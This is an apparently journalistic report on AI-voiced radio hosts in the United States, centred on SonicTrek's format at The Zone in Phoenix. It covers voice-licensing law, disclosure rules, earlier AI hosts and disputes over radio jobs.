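Denver made a more ambitious promise about emergencies. He said the AI host can start talking about a storm or other crisis as soon as it hits, telling listeners where to find help and how to reach FEMA, the federal disaster agency. American stations already relay official warnings through the Emergency Alert System, which can interrupt programming automatically even when nobody is at the station. An AI host could add details that the short official alerts leave out, such as which shelters are open. Those details change by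 the hour during a disaster, and rumours about them spread on the social networks that Futuri's software monitors. Listeners need the information quickly, but a person needs to check these breaks more than any others, and Denver didn't say who would.

The other half of the promise concerns music. Denver complained that stations keep playing the same 200 songs, chosen because nobody dislikes them. At 12 songs an hour in equal rotation, a station would play all 200 in less than 17 hours. He proposed adding "oh wow" songs, old favourites that a listener hasn't heard for years, based on what was popular in each city. The scheduling software can manage a separate library for every station, but somebody has to find out which forgotten records were once popular in Tucson or Tulsa. Denver didn't explain how SonicTrek would do this, and he said in the same interview that stations now do hardly any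 music research.

Barrett Media also reported a claim that the content adapts continuously to listeners' preferences. An ordinary FM receiver sends nothing back to the station, so information about preferences would have to come from online listening, social media or surveys, and might not represent the people listening in their cars.

Outsiders could test very little of this before the end of 2025. SonicTrek had put two formats online, Phoebe and then Starship, along with recorded samples of the others. In the hour Ross listened to, Phoebe handled weather and a community calendar. All 15 songs he logged were familiar well beyond Washington, but one hour from one city isn't enough to tell whether another city would get different songs. None of the published reviews covered an emergency.

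In QZVX's *AI-Powered Radio Revolution or Cash-Grab Exit?*, the former broadcaster Jason Remington mocked the offer as an invitation to "fire everybody, set up the automation, and lock the door". He didn't say he had listened to a format either. The evidence improved slightly in January 2026, when Ross heard fluent announcements of local events on The Zone.

### Who owns a voice

SonicTrek's formats depend on permission from the people whose voices they use. In the United States, copyright covers a recording of a voice and often belongs to the station or company that made the recording. A separate right, the right of publicity, lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their name, likeness and, in many states, a distinctive voice. It comes from state law, so its scope varies.

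The leading case on voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded in the 1970s, for a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, but a federal appeals court held that Midler could still sue. The court reasoned that companies that deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product take something that belongs to the singer.

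In *When the Library Talks Back*, the media lawyer Matthew Harrison applies the case to radio archives. He imagines that SiriusXM buys every recording of Howard Stern's show and trains a model on them to make new episodes. Owning the copyright would let the company repeat and excerpt the old shows, but would not by itself permit new performances in Stern's voice. Labeling the new episodes as AI-made would prevent confusion, but it would not replace Stern's consent. The company's right to make them would depend on what his contract granted, and older contracts often don't mention future technologies.

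The same distinction applies to the original Zone in Phoenix. A company that owned tapes of Kevin Malvey's 1990s shows could probably replay an old break, but it would need his agreement to have a voice model of him introduce a new song.

It is unclear how far *Midler* protects radio hosts. The court limited its ruling to imitations of widely known professional singers made to sell a product. An afternoon host known in one city might struggle to qualify, and introducing a record on air is less clearly advertising than a car commercial. A station that also uses the host's name has a weaker defense, because the right of publicity also covers names.

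The court also found that California's publicity statute didn't cover Midler's claim, because it applies to the use of a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. Midler won under common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case. A voice model doesn't fit neatly into either situation, since the speaker never said the words and no other person is imitating the speaker.

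### David Greene's suit against Google

A California court may have to decide how that law applies to AI. David Greene, a former co-host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google on January 23, 2026, eight days after The Zone's launch. His complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), concerns NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts. Greene says the male host has his voice and that he never agreed to this. He is suing under the California statute and the common-law right, and for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

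Google says the voice comes from a professional actor it paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The complaint cites a forensic analysis that found, with 53 to 60% confidence, that the voice was trained on Greene's recordings. If the figure is a probability, it is only a little above the 50% that a civil plaintiff must exceed, and a court would want to know how the software calculates it.

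Even if Greene lost the argument about training, he could still have a case under *Midler*, where nobody had copied a recording. He would need evidence that Google set out to imitate him. If Google hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene, the actor has as much right to license his natural voice as Greene has to license his own.

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's complaint was really about copied recordings and that federal copyright law therefore displaced his state claims. Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to state court on July 23, 2026, according to Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*. In *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026), Breyer held that the claims rest on what the AI produces, Greene's likeness, and not on what went into it. He called them "just like those in Midler,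 but with AI rather than a voice actor", according to Hussain (2026), in *Greene v. Google LLC*. He did not decide Google's motion to dismiss.

If other courts follow Breyer's reasoning, a company that owns a presenter's old tapes will find it harder to use copyright as a defence when it generates new speech in the presenter's voice. SonicTrek avoids the dispute over consent by naming most of its speakers and signing contracts with them, though what the speakers agreed to is a separate question.

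### Arizona law and the NO FAKES bill

Arizona's right of publicity comes mainly from court decisions. In *In re Estate of Reynolds* (2014), the state's Court of Appeals recognised the right and held that it can pass to heirs. The court followed a standard legal definition that covers a name, a likeness or "other indicia of identity". A recognisable voice would plausibly count, but the decision does not address voice models. A contract can specify that another state's law governs it.

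A national supplier would face different rules in every state where it had a station. The NO FAKES bill would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that both those who produce an unauthorised replica and those who distribute it would be liable. A radio station could therefore be liable as well as its supplier, so its owner would have good reason to ask to see the hosts' contracts.

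The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The approved version set penalties of up to $750,000 and limited replica licences to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. NetChoice argued that websites would delete lawful material to avoid the risk of penalties.

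On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz, chair of the Commerce Committee, alone blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Speakers therefore still had to rely on state law and their contracts.

### What a licence should settle

Voice actors' associations sum up their demands as consent, compensation and control, according to The Logic. For a radio host, consent starts with deciding which uses of the voice to allow. A host who is happy to introduce songs may not want to endorse a casino or a political candidate, but once a voice model exists, typing a sentence is enough to produce either endorsement.

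The licence should also say where the voice may appear. RadioToday's *Reelworld launches US AI voices for radio imaging* (2026) describes a supplier that licenses each AI voice to one station per market, with no limit on use. This exclusivity keeps rival stations in the market from using the same voice. The speaker might want a different protection, such as a list of cities where the clone may not compete with the speaker's live work.

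Speakers would find it difficult to approve every script if their AI voices read different ones in each city. Ashley Elzinga could be expected to review AI Ashley's lines for one shift in Portland, but a speaker whose model produces 96 different breaks a day in each of 20 cities would have 1,920 to approve daily. A workable contract might instead ban certain subjects, require the speaker's approval for commercials and give the speaker a quick way to get offensive or false breaks removed.

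An end date matters more for a voice model than for a job, because the model can be used indefinitely after the presenter resigns. The licence should state when it expires, whether the speaker can withdraw earlier, how soon the station must take the clone off the air, and whether the supplier must delete the model as well as the recordings. It should also cover the speaker's death.

Performers can be paid for the recording session, for the use of their voice, or for both. An agreement from SAG-AFTRA (2024), the union for American actors and broadcasters, sets minimum fees of $563 for the first hour of recording for a voice model and $148 for each further half hour. The developer adds 18.75% for health and retirement plans. At these rates, a two-hour session would earn the performer $859 and cost the developer about $1,020. If a station then used the model for 96 breaks a day and paid nothing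 more, the fee would come to about two and a half cents a break over the first year.

Payment for use prevents that. SAG-AFTRA's terms for AI-customised audio commercials include the example of a coffee advertisement that opens with a different greeting in the morning, afternoon and evening. The performer receives $550 for making the commercial, half a session fee for the digital replica and a further fee based on how long the advertisement runs, which is $1,210 for a year of unlimited online use. If the session fee is also $550, the performer earns $2,035 in all. These rates are for advertising, and a radio host's breaks would need a separate scale. BionicVO, a voice service founded by the radio advertising producer Dan Price, promises to pay its actors each time a client uses their voices, according to ACCESS Newswire's *Oink Ink Radio Founder Dan Price Announces BionicVO, an AI Voice Platform*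 (2026).

The terms and fees of the Phoenix licences are not public. Radio Ink reported that The Zone's voices are "licensed directly from the talent", and Denver said that the presenters had licensed them "to us", meaning SonicTrek. Unless Zelus has a separate agreement with the presenters, it would lose its hosts if it changed supplier. Only the presenters and SonicTrek know whether the presenters earn more when SonicTrek signs another station, whether they can reject a script and whether they can withdraw their voices.

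## The launch in January 2026 and whether it was the first

Venta reported that day that The Zone opened with U2's "Where the Streets Have No Name", followed by R.E.M.'s "It's the End of the World as We Know It", the Lumineers, Teddy Swims and Barenaked Ladies. The Zone was the first station to take a format from SonicTrek, which had introduced itself to the industry exactly three months earlier. SonicTrek made a fifth format for Phoenix, "Where Music Matters", using the voices of four Triple A veterans. Zelus had passed over SonicTrek's four original formats, and one RadioInsight reader asked why it hadn't chosen Phoebe.

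### The four voices

Dennis Constantine programs The Zone's format, and one of its AI hosts speaks in his voice. An AI host with Nicole Sandler's voice is on at midday, and one with Kevin Malvey's voice is on during afternoon drive. Sandler is also known for political talk shows, including one on the Air America network. Malvey worked at the original KZON in the mid-1990s. Sean Marten comes from KINK in Portland, Oregon. The launch announcements give no hours for Constantine or Marten.

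Mike Agovino of SonicTrek said Zelus had wanted a format with "familiar localized voices within a tight window". Malvey's voice best fits "familiar" and "localized", since some Phoenix listeners would remember it. The launch coverage doesn't connect the other three with Phoenix radio, although Triple A fans elsewhere may know them. The "tight window" is easier to believe, because a voice model takes little time to make once the recordings exist, and Constantine already worked for SonicTrek.

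The other executives talked about localization and money. Michael Cutchall called the station part of "the continuous evolution of radio". Joel Denver said it would help Zelus "re-engage listeners and re-energize sales", according to RAMP's *SonicTrek.ai, Zelus Return AAA To Phoenix*. In a press release that Phoenix New Times summarised, Zelus stressed that it was augmenting DJs, not replacing them. The Wow Factor had left 94.9 with no DJs to augment or replace, so neither word describes the station very well.

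### What people do and what AI does

According to Radio Ink, people decided on the music selection, format structure and general approach to imaging, and AI systems carry out those decisions. Zelus similarly distinguished "human music curation" from AI-driven delivery. By both accounts, people designed the station, but it is unclear whether people or AI do several of the daily jobs.

| Job | People's part | AI's part | What the companies haven't explained |
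|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the format | Constantine and SonicTrek | None reported | How much Zelus contributed |
| Choosing songs | People curate the music | Carries out their choices | Whether AI or ordinary scheduling software puts the songs in order |
| Imaging | People set the approach | Carries it out | Who wrote the slogans, and whose voice reads them |
| Writing breaks | Unclear | Futuri's tools can write them | Whether anyone edits or approves the scripts |
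| Speaking | Four presenters licensed their voices | Voice models produce the speech | How much the presenters recorded for the models |
| Playback | Unclear | Carries out the schedule | Whether anyone monitors the station overnight |

The writing of the breaks matters most to a listener. Futuri, SonicTrek's technology partner, advertises in *AudioAI* that its software turns live data and local information into "human-sounding segments". SonicTrek's launch announcement mentioned "dynamic writing". Neither phrase makes clear whether an editor is involved.

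"Executed through AI systems" could also describe very different ways of programming the music. Ordinary scheduling software has followed a program director's rules for decades, and few people would call it AI. A newer system from the Los Angeles company Super Hi-Fi, which Audacy began using on a Denver country station in October 2024, does more. According to Radio World's *Inside Audacy's AI-Driven Station in Denver*, programmers set rotations and rules, and a tool called Composer draws on past radio data to put the songs and imaging in order. Another tool, Magic Stitch, times each transition and can make an instrumental version of a song to lengthen its introduction if a host talks too long.

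That last feature would help an AI host that can't pace its talk to the record, because the software stretches the music to fit the speech. SonicTrek hasn't described anything like it at The Zone. At the Denver station, AI arranges the music and the voices are human, which is almost the reverse of The Zone.

### Ross's review

Sean Ross published his review on January 23, after listening at several points in the first days. On the second day he heard a voice say, "This is Dennis Constantine. Actually, what you're hearing is my avatar talking." The AI Constantine explained the arrangement and said it was a little odd to hear his thoughts expressed differently. Ross thought the break sounded fluid, as did announcements in the AI voices of Constantine and Sandler about a multicultural festival that weekend and other local events.

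The song introductions, which radio people call frontsells, were worse. They often reminded Ross of AllMusic, an online encyclopedia of recordings. One morning an AI host introduced Sting's "Desert Rose" as "a meditation on longing and mirage". Almost all Triple A listeners have heard the song many times and formed an opinion of it. The Zone had short produced introductions for brand-new songs, so the AI hosts were describing songs that needed no description. Ross suggested that the hosts at least introduce the new ones.

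Source material written for print, an old complaint of Ross's, may partly explain why the same hosts handled a festival well and a Sting record badly. Event organisers, by contrast, often write notices to be read aloud, and a notice only has to give the name, place and time. Ross thinks the problem matters more in Triple A than elsewhere, because the format depends so heavily on what hosts want to tell listeners about the music.

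A person may also have written the better breaks. The avatar announcement describes Constantine's reaction to hearing himself, and a station would have good reason not to leave its first explanation of AI to a language model. If Constantine wrote it, the break is good evidence that the voice model works well, but not that the software can write. To test the voice and the writing separately, the real Constantine could record some of the AI's scripts, and listeners could hear both versions without knowing which is which. If a song introduction sounds stilted in both, the problem is in the writing.

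Ross enjoyed the music more than the talk. He liked how the station moved from Neil Young's "Heart of Gold" to Tame Impala's "Dracula", and from Sam Smith's "Stay With Me" to the Clash's "London Calling", without sounding awkward. He also logged 15 songs in a row on January 16, starting at 8:30 a.m. They cover more than half a century:

- **Before 1990:** Creedence Clearwater Revival's "Proud Mary", Peter Tosh's "(You Gotta Walk) Don't Look Back", the Clash's "Lost in the Supermarket" and Depeche Mode's "People Are People".
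- **The 1990s:** Sneaker Pimps' "6 Underground".
- **2000 to 2019:** The Script's "Breakeven", Kings of Leon's "Use Somebody", the Avett Brothers' "I and Love and You", Hozier's "Take Me to Church", Cold War Kids' "First" and Cafuné's "Tek It".
- **Since 2024:** Gigi Perez's "Sailor Song", Sombr's "Undressed", Portugal. The Man's "Tanana" and Of Monsters and Men's "Ordinary Creature".

This is a recognisable Triple A mix, though a tightly researched pop station would avoid a few of the choices, such as the Peter Tosh record. Nothing in the list is obviously specific to Phoenix, but Ross had no second list to compare it with because no other city had the format in January 2026.

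Ross's review is the most detailed account of how The Zone sounded at the start, but it is one person's early impression. He didn't count how many breaks he heard or how many sounded stilted, and he knew that every voice was synthetic. He listens as a programming consultant, and a commuter may not notice a clumsy song introduction or may dislike it more than he did. Ross noted that a five-day-old station with live hosts would have some clunkiness too, and he thought the AI hosts could loosen up, "but just a little".

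### Was it the first?

The claim that The Zone was first came from Radio Ink, which put "US Radio's First All-AI On-Air Lineup" in its headline. Cutchall, Denver and Agovino did not make that claim in their launch statements. They described The Zone as SonicTrek's fifth AI-infused format.

The headline's claim to a first depends on several conditions. The station has to be American and use only AI hosts across its whole schedule, not just for one shift. "Radio" implies a broadcast signal as well as an internet stream, and "lineup" suggests more than one host and an arrangement the station means to keep. If any one of these conditions is dropped, there is an earlier candidate.

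| Service | AI hosts | When they were on | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couleur 3, Switzerland | Clones of five presenters | 13 hours on April 27, 2023 | One day only, and outside the US |
| Live 95.5, Portland | AI Ashley | One shift, from June 2023 | People hosted the rest of the day |
| Absolut Radio AI, Germany | kAI, joined by AIleen in 2024 | All day, from August 2023 | Outside the US |
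| OFF Radio Kraków, Poland | Three invented presenters | Less than a week in October 2024 | A short trial, and outside the US |
| Phoebe, SonicTrek's demonstration | Phoebe | Launched in October 2025 | One host, on a stream with no station |
| The Zone, Phoenix | Four licensed voices | All day, from January 2026 | None |

The Zone was clearly not the first AI-hosted station in the world. Absolut Radio AI, a German station, has been on digital radio in the Braunschweig area since the end of August 2023, more than two years before The Zone launched. An AI host, kAI, presents it 24 hours a day, and a second, AIleen, joined in August 2024, according to WorldDAB's *BLM approves Germany's first AI radio station*. RedTech reported that Radio Lozärn in central Switzerland also put an AI host, Mike, on digital radio.

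AI Ashley is the best-known American predecessor, but it was on air only from 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. each day, according to TechSpot. It seems to have shared that shift with recordings of the real Ashley Elzinga. Rock 108 in Waterloo, Iowa, still had its AI host Tori in December 2025, a month before The Zone's launch, but she worked alongside a human air staff, who had invented most of her personality, Iowa Public Radio (2025) reported. The University of Florida's student-run station GHQ planned an AI personality named Q to read hourly weather and event updates using material from staff and students.

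An earlier American synthetic DJ, ANDY, from WellSaid Labs and Super Hi-Fi, dates from 2021. WellSaid Labs built its voice, which was that of Andy Chanley, the afternoon host at the Southern California public station KCSN. Taipei Times (2021) described ANDY's performance as a demonstration. According to GeekWire, the companies intended it for streaming services, so it is a precedent for synthetic DJs but not for a radio station run on them.

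Several American stations have been called a "first" because they use AI behind the scenes. Super Hi-Fi (2024) called Audacy's Denver station the first commercial FM station scheduled and automated entirely by AI. Like The Zone, it uses a translator to repeat an HD2 subchannel, but people supply the voices. The blog post *First AI Radio Station* (2024) reviews this and similar claims, including one about WPBB in Tampa, which also has human hosts. The writer objects that stations used tape machines for automation long before, including one that was supposedly fully automated in 1969, and on that view only the computer-generated talk is new.

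The closest precedent is Phoebe, SonicTrek's own demonstration stream, which began three months before The Zone. The podcast BRANDwidth on Demand introduced SonicTrek as "the world's first totally AI radio format company" before The Zone existed. SonicTrek could fairly say that Phoebe came first as a format, but no broadcaster had bought it.

Online stations are harder to rule out, because anyone can start one and few people keep track. Hit Radio AI, for example, had no hosts when RadioInsight reviewed it in January 2025, but its creator, Dave Solomon, expected to add AI ones soon. If he did that year, his stream may have had an all-AI lineup of hosts before The Zone did.

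No earlier American broadcast station with only AI hosts is known, though one may have existed. Futuri had been offering since 2023 to power an entire station with RadioGPT, and a small-town owner who accepted might not have issued a press release. *Workdays with Thy* in Sydney shows that even a big-city station can use an AI host for a long time before anyone writes about it. Radio Ink's headline is probably right about American broadcast radio but would be wrong about radio in general.

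### "All-AI" and "AI-infused"

Radio Ink's headline used "all-AI", but the article reported that SonicTrek prefers "AI-infused" to "fully automated". In October 2025, Radio Online's *Denver, Agovino Launch SonicTrek.ai With Futuri Partnership* had described the first four formats as "fully automated", though this may not have been the company's own wording.

"All-AI" accurately describes only the station's on-air lineup, in which every host is synthetic. A person designed the format, people sell the advertising, and the songs in Ross's log are by human musicians. Hit Radio AI is closer to an all-AI station because it plays music that people make with AI tools.

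"AI-infused" fits the whole operation better, but it obscures whether a person or software is speaking, which is what a listener would most want to know. Someone who reads that a station has AI-infused hosts might reasonably imagine human presenters who use AI to prepare. Radio Online added to the confusion at the launch by writing that The Zone would blend AI with "licensed human voices". The presenters licensed their voices, but the speech on the air comes from software. Venta's phrase, "'24/7 AI-infused' voices", is a little clearer because it puts the company's term in quotation marks.

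"Fully automated" doesn't mean the same thing as "hosted by AI". A station can run unattended without any AI, as The Wow Factor could with its songs and slogans. A station with AI hosts isn't fully automated if a person checks every break. An outsider can't tell how well the term fits The Zone without knowing who checks its scripts.

### What listeners were told, and what the law required

Zelus was far more open about the AI than CADA had been about Thy. It announced the technology in its press release and explained it in the avatar break on the second day, and one of the station's slogans was "powered by intelligence, guided by taste".

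It's unclear how many listeners heard the avatar explanation, because Ross didn't report how often it ran. Someone who missed it and later heard Malvey's voice announce a record in the afternoon could easily take it for Malvey, especially after hearing him on the old Zone. The slogan is too vague to correct that mistake, because "intelligence" could refer to the programmers. Absolut Radio AI has a clearer slogan, "artificial intelligence presents here". At Rock 108, human colleagues refer to "AI DJ Tori" on the air, and the station's website has a page about her. Coverage of The Zone's launch doesn't describe what its website told visitors about the hosts.

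When The Zone launched, no Federal Communications Commission rule specifically required a station to identify an AI host. In February 2024, the agency ruled that the legal restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. That July, it proposed requiring broadcasters to announce when a political advertisement contains AI-generated material. It had not adopted the proposal by the time of the launch, and the requirement would not have covered a host introducing songs.

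An older FCC rule comes closer to covering AI hosts. It requires a station to announce that material is recorded if the station tries to create the impression that it is happening live, or if the time of the event is especially important. An AI break that described a storm as if it were happening outside the studio window might fall under this rule. But the rule is about when something was recorded, not whether a human spoke. Stations have used voice-tracked hosts for decades without labelling each break, and an AI host who says "That was Hozier" is in much the same position.

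State laws at the time also left ordinary AI hosting mostly alone:

- **California** restricts bots that mislead people online about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The Zone's stream reaches California, but playing songs and naming them would not meet those conditions.
- **Utah** requires some businesses to disclose generative AI to customers who interact with it. A radio listener can't ask an AI host a question during a break.
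- **New York** passed a law in 2025 on synthetic performers in advertisements, due to take effect in June 2026. It exempts audio advertisements.
- **Arizona** requires a disclosure on certain deceptive deepfakes of political candidates shortly before an election. None of The Zone's four presenters was one.

Legislatures have been adding to these laws every year, so a station that launches later can't assume the rules from January 2026 still apply. The NO FAKES bill, which was still a bill in the autumn, is mainly about permission. A station that already had its presenters' consent could comply with such a law without telling its audience anything.

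Commercials carry more legal risk than song introductions, because general rules against deceptive advertising apply whatever technology a station uses. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission and seven states, including Arizona, accused Google and iHeartMedia of airing endorsements in which radio presenters praised a phone they had never used. The companies settled for about $9.4 million. An AI host can't use a phone or eat at a restaurant, so if The Zone had the AI Malvey recommend a place for its tacos, the recommendation would be honest only if the real Malvey had eaten there and liked them.

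## The dispute over jobs and what listeners want

Sellers and critics of AI hosts agree that American radio had cut many of its presenters before the software arrived, but they disagree about whether AI hosts make up for that loss or make it permanent.

### Hours with no host

Supporters of AI hosts first point to the shifts that nobody works. Ross noted that when SonicTrek launched, Futuri argued that AI hosts were meant for hours that had no presenter or were badly voice-tracked, not for replacing local presenters. If a station plays only songs and slogans overnight, an AI host can give listeners local information, such as a storm forecast, without taking anyone's shift.

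Joel Denver of SonicTrek applied the argument to whole stations in his interview with BRANDwidth on Demand. He described stations with good signals that their owners use mainly to run extra commercials, and said a localized format could make these stations profitable on their own. When the interviewer asked about programmers who see AI as a "big pink slip", Denver replied that many of these stations have "almost no staff" to lose. He also expected presenters with strong personalities and local knowledge to keep finding work.

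Phil Becker, who brought AI Ashley to Portland, told Jacobs that radio had eliminated its programming payroll 20 years earlier, so AI would not rescue the industry financially but might improve its programming. He called the technology "a job amplifier" and compared it to the drum machine, which created work for drum programmers even though some musicians swore they would never use it.

Licensing also lets veteran presenters earn money from a voice model, whether they have no radio job or work elsewhere, as Ashley Elzinga did when she moved to a morning show in Michigan. According to Ross, when The Zone launched, Dennis Constantine and Nicole Sandler received dozens of friendly comments from colleagues delighted to have them back on the radio.

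All of this depends on one condition, which is that the hour would otherwise have stayed empty.

### Why critics doubt that condition

Jimmy Risk, SonicTrek's founder, wrote under Ross's review of Phoebe that the company's purpose "has never been to replace people". Another reader, Zeb Norris, replied that there was "ZERO chance" SonicTrek would turn down a station that wanted to replace people.

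Norris's objection holds even if Risk is sincere. A supplier earns money from each station that signs and has no reason to ask what the owner would have done otherwise. An owner with four live hosts can buy the same format as an owner with none. WHLF in Virginia, for example, has already turned its live morning show over to Futuri's software.

A job can also be lost without being counted as a layoff. One commenter on Jacobs's interview, who signed as Mel, pointed out that after Elzinga left for another city, Live 95.5 generated a voice instead of hiring a successor. Mel wrote, "that's a job lost". Another commenter, Brian Walker, replied to the drum machine comparison that studio musicians had lost a great deal of work to drum machines and sampling. Walker and Becker can both be right, because the people who gained work weren't necessarily the people who lost it.

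Licensing income may not last either. In the same discussion, Jim Cutler predicted that suppliers would blend the best features of several famous voices into a new one and pay nobody. Kevin Malvey has some protection from this in Phoenix, where people may remember him. A station has less reason to license the voice of a presenter its listeners have never heard of when it can use an invented one for free.

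The other main objection is about companionship. Streaming services have almost any song on demand, so radio has to offer something else. Barrett Media's *Radio Personalities Are Why People Listen* argues that in radio "people are the commodity", yet the industry keeps cutting them. One reader of Jacobs's interview, Dave Mason, tuned in to Live 95.5 and heard Ashley complain that she hadn't slept well. He didn't say whether this was Elzinga telling listeners about her own night or her clone, in which case the complaint was made up.

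Supporters can reply that much of radio's companionship is already prerecorded. A host may record Friday's breaks on Tuesday for a dozen cities, and so isn't there with listeners on Friday. But that host is a real person who may really have slept badly, and listeners can meet a local host at a street fair. This matters to some people more than to others. Sam Gavin, who remembered the old Zone from living in Phoenix 20 years earlier, asked in a comment under Ross's review why anyone would want "fake jocks" to introduce songs that were stale even then.

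### Did Phoenix lose any jobs?

The Wow Factor had no presenters on 94.9, so The Zone isn't known to have displaced any. It is harder to tell whether Zelus would have hired people for a new station if it couldn't have bought AI hosts.

The median announcer at an American radio station earned $18.95 an hour in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Announcers and DJs*. At that rate, live hosts around the clock would cost about $166,000 a year before taxes and benefits (8,760 hours × $18.95) and fill a little over four full-time jobs. Voice-tracking 96 breaks takes 128 minutes a day, or about 780 hours a year. That work would amount to little more than a third of one job and cost less than $15,000. An AI format saves money over voice tracking only if it costs the station less than that.

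Judging by its record, Zelus was unlikely to hire four live hosts. It ran 94.9 without presenters for more than a year, and when a morning host left its pop stations, it bought a syndicated show. It might well have kept The Wow Factor on both frequencies, in which case nobody lost a job to AI.

But Zelus decided the new station needed hosts, since Triple A depends on them. Without voice models, it could have paid the same four veterans to record their own breaks from wherever they live. The people most likely to have lost work to The Zone's AI hosts are therefore the four who licensed their voices. They are better off if their licences pay more than a few hours of recording a week would have, or if they prefer to spend those hours on something else.

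### Announcers' jobs and the layoffs of 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 24,100 broadcast announcers and radio DJs in the United States in 2024. It projects a 6% decline to 22,800 by 2034, while employment in all occupations grows by 3%. The Bureau gives consolidation as the first reason and adds that more stations may run without live DJs or with AI ones, but it doesn't estimate how many jobs either change will remove.

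A little over half of these announcers work at radio stations. In May 2024 there were 13,710 of them, holding about a quarter of all radio station jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Broadcasting BLS statistics on Radio Day* (2025). Their average pay was $62,330 a year, but the median hourly wage comes to about $39,400 for a year of full-time work. A small number of highly paid hosts raise the average. Replacing those hosts would save stations the most money per job, but they are also the hardest to replace without losing listeners.

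iHeartMedia, the former Clear Channel, cut jobs repeatedly in 2026:

- **Spring:** At least four regional leaders left as part of a plan to save $100 million, according to Radio Ink's *Multiple Regional Leaders Out At iHeartMedia In Latest Layoffs*.
- **April:** The company cut sales staff one week and programmers and presenters the next. One of them had co-hosted a morning show in Asheville, North Carolina, for eleven years, as Venta (2026), in *Additional Names From This Week’s iHeartMedia Layoffs Continue To Filter Out*, reported.
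- **May:** iHeart added another $50 million to the target, for a total of $150 million a year. The new phase included AI adoption, layoffs, fewer vendors and cheaper premises, according to Media Confidential's *iHeartMedia* (2026).
- **June:** Layoffs hit programming in dozens of markets. Radio Ink's *iHeartMedia Layoffs Hit Programming Hard in Cost-Cutting Push* lists Lois Lewis, a programmer in Phoenix, and Erica Coleman, who hosted afternoons in both Indianapolis and Louisville. Coleman's departure left two cities without their afternoon host.

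iHeart doesn't allow AI hosts on its stations, so these presenters didn't lose their shifts to them. AI may have contributed in other ways. The June memo described a technology-driven change in how the company programs its stations, with more speed and precision across markets. If software lets one programmer look after more stations, the company needs fewer programmers. Radio Online reported that iHeart would also create new roles. The $150 million covers every kind of saving, so it doesn't reveal how much the company expects from AI.

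Weak advertising explains more. iHeart's total revenue was growing, but its broadcast revenue fell 5% in the third quarter of 2026 (RadioInsight, *iHeartMedia Q3 Revenue Rises 3.3% While Broadcast Segment Drops 5%*, 2026). The company blamed local television for keeping political advertising that usually spills over to radio (Coats, *iHeart Looks to Programmatic to Set 2027 Radio Revenue Right*, 2026). The radio division's profit fell 43% to $68 million, though most of that drop came from non-cash marketing costs (Rijo, *iHeartMedia cuts 2026 profit forecast by up to $250m as radio slides*, 2026).

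Cumulus, another large radio group, laid off on-air staff across the country in November, weeks after leaving bankruptcy. Coats (2026) noted in *Cumulus Dumps Talent Nationwide Weeks After Bankruptcy Exit* that the company's staffing pledge to the FCC covered only newsrooms. Large owners were laying off hosts like this long before anyone sold AI hosts.

AI hosts could still make the cuts harder to reverse. If an owner dismisses an afternoon host for lack of money, the station has hours without a host, which Futuri says its product is meant to fill. The owner can then add an AI host and truthfully say that it replaced nobody. When advertising recovers, the owner has less reason to hire a person because the shift no longer sounds empty.

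### What "Guaranteed Human" promises

On November 24, 2025, less than two months before The Zone's launch, iHeart's stations began adding "Guaranteed Human" to their hourly identification. Tom Poleman, a senior programming executive, explained the policy in a memo, which Venta (2025) published in full in *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign*.

The memo rules out AI-generated personalities and music with synthetic vocalists presented as human, including in the podcasts iHeart publishes. The ban also covers imaging, according to Radio Ink's *iHeartMedia Draws Industry Line Against AI Voices With New Policy*. Saga Communications, by contrast, keeps human presenters but uses cloned voices for imaging and promotions across its 113 stations.

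iHeart's policy is much stricter about voices than about where the words come from. The memo encourages the use of AI behind the scenes for scheduling, audience analysis, workflow, editing and show prep, which is the material a host collects before going on the air. A human presenter could read out an item that AI helped to prepare, but AI Ashley would break the rules even if a program director had written every word she spoke.

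The "Guaranteed Human" pledge also doesn't require presenters to be live or local, so someone who records breaks for five other cities still meets it. It doesn't protect jobs either. In the memo announcing the June layoffs, iHeart promised that "Guaranteed Human" would remain central to the company. Rahul Sabnis, iHeart's chief creative officer, described the pledge as a declared value rather than a technical rule and didn't claim to have worked out every borderline case, according to Radio Ink's *iHeart CCO Crunches the Numbers Behind ‘Guaranteed Human’*. One reader of Venta's article thought the slogan would make listeners wonder whether the hosts had been human before.

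The research behind the policy is an online survey of 2,007 American adults that Critical Mass Media conducted for iHeartMedia (2025) from August 8 to 13, 2025. Poleman wrote in the memo that 90% of consumers want their media to come from real humans. In its press release, the company instead wrote that nine in ten believe "it's important to know" that a real person created the media they consume. Someone who only wants to be told whether a person made something might agree with the second statement but not the first. The company also reported that three-quarters don't want AI anywhere near their media and entertainment, which is closer to Poleman's claim.

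According to the memo, 96% find "Guaranteed Human" content appealing. People have little reason to call it unappealing, and the figure doesn't measure what they would give up to get it. iHeart also had a commercial interest in the findings. It presented them to advertisers, and iHeartMedia's *The “Human” Consumer* (2025) gives the aim as "to inform your marketing decisions". Other surveys have similar results, but their questions are often about something slightly different from AI hosts.

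### What listeners tell surveys

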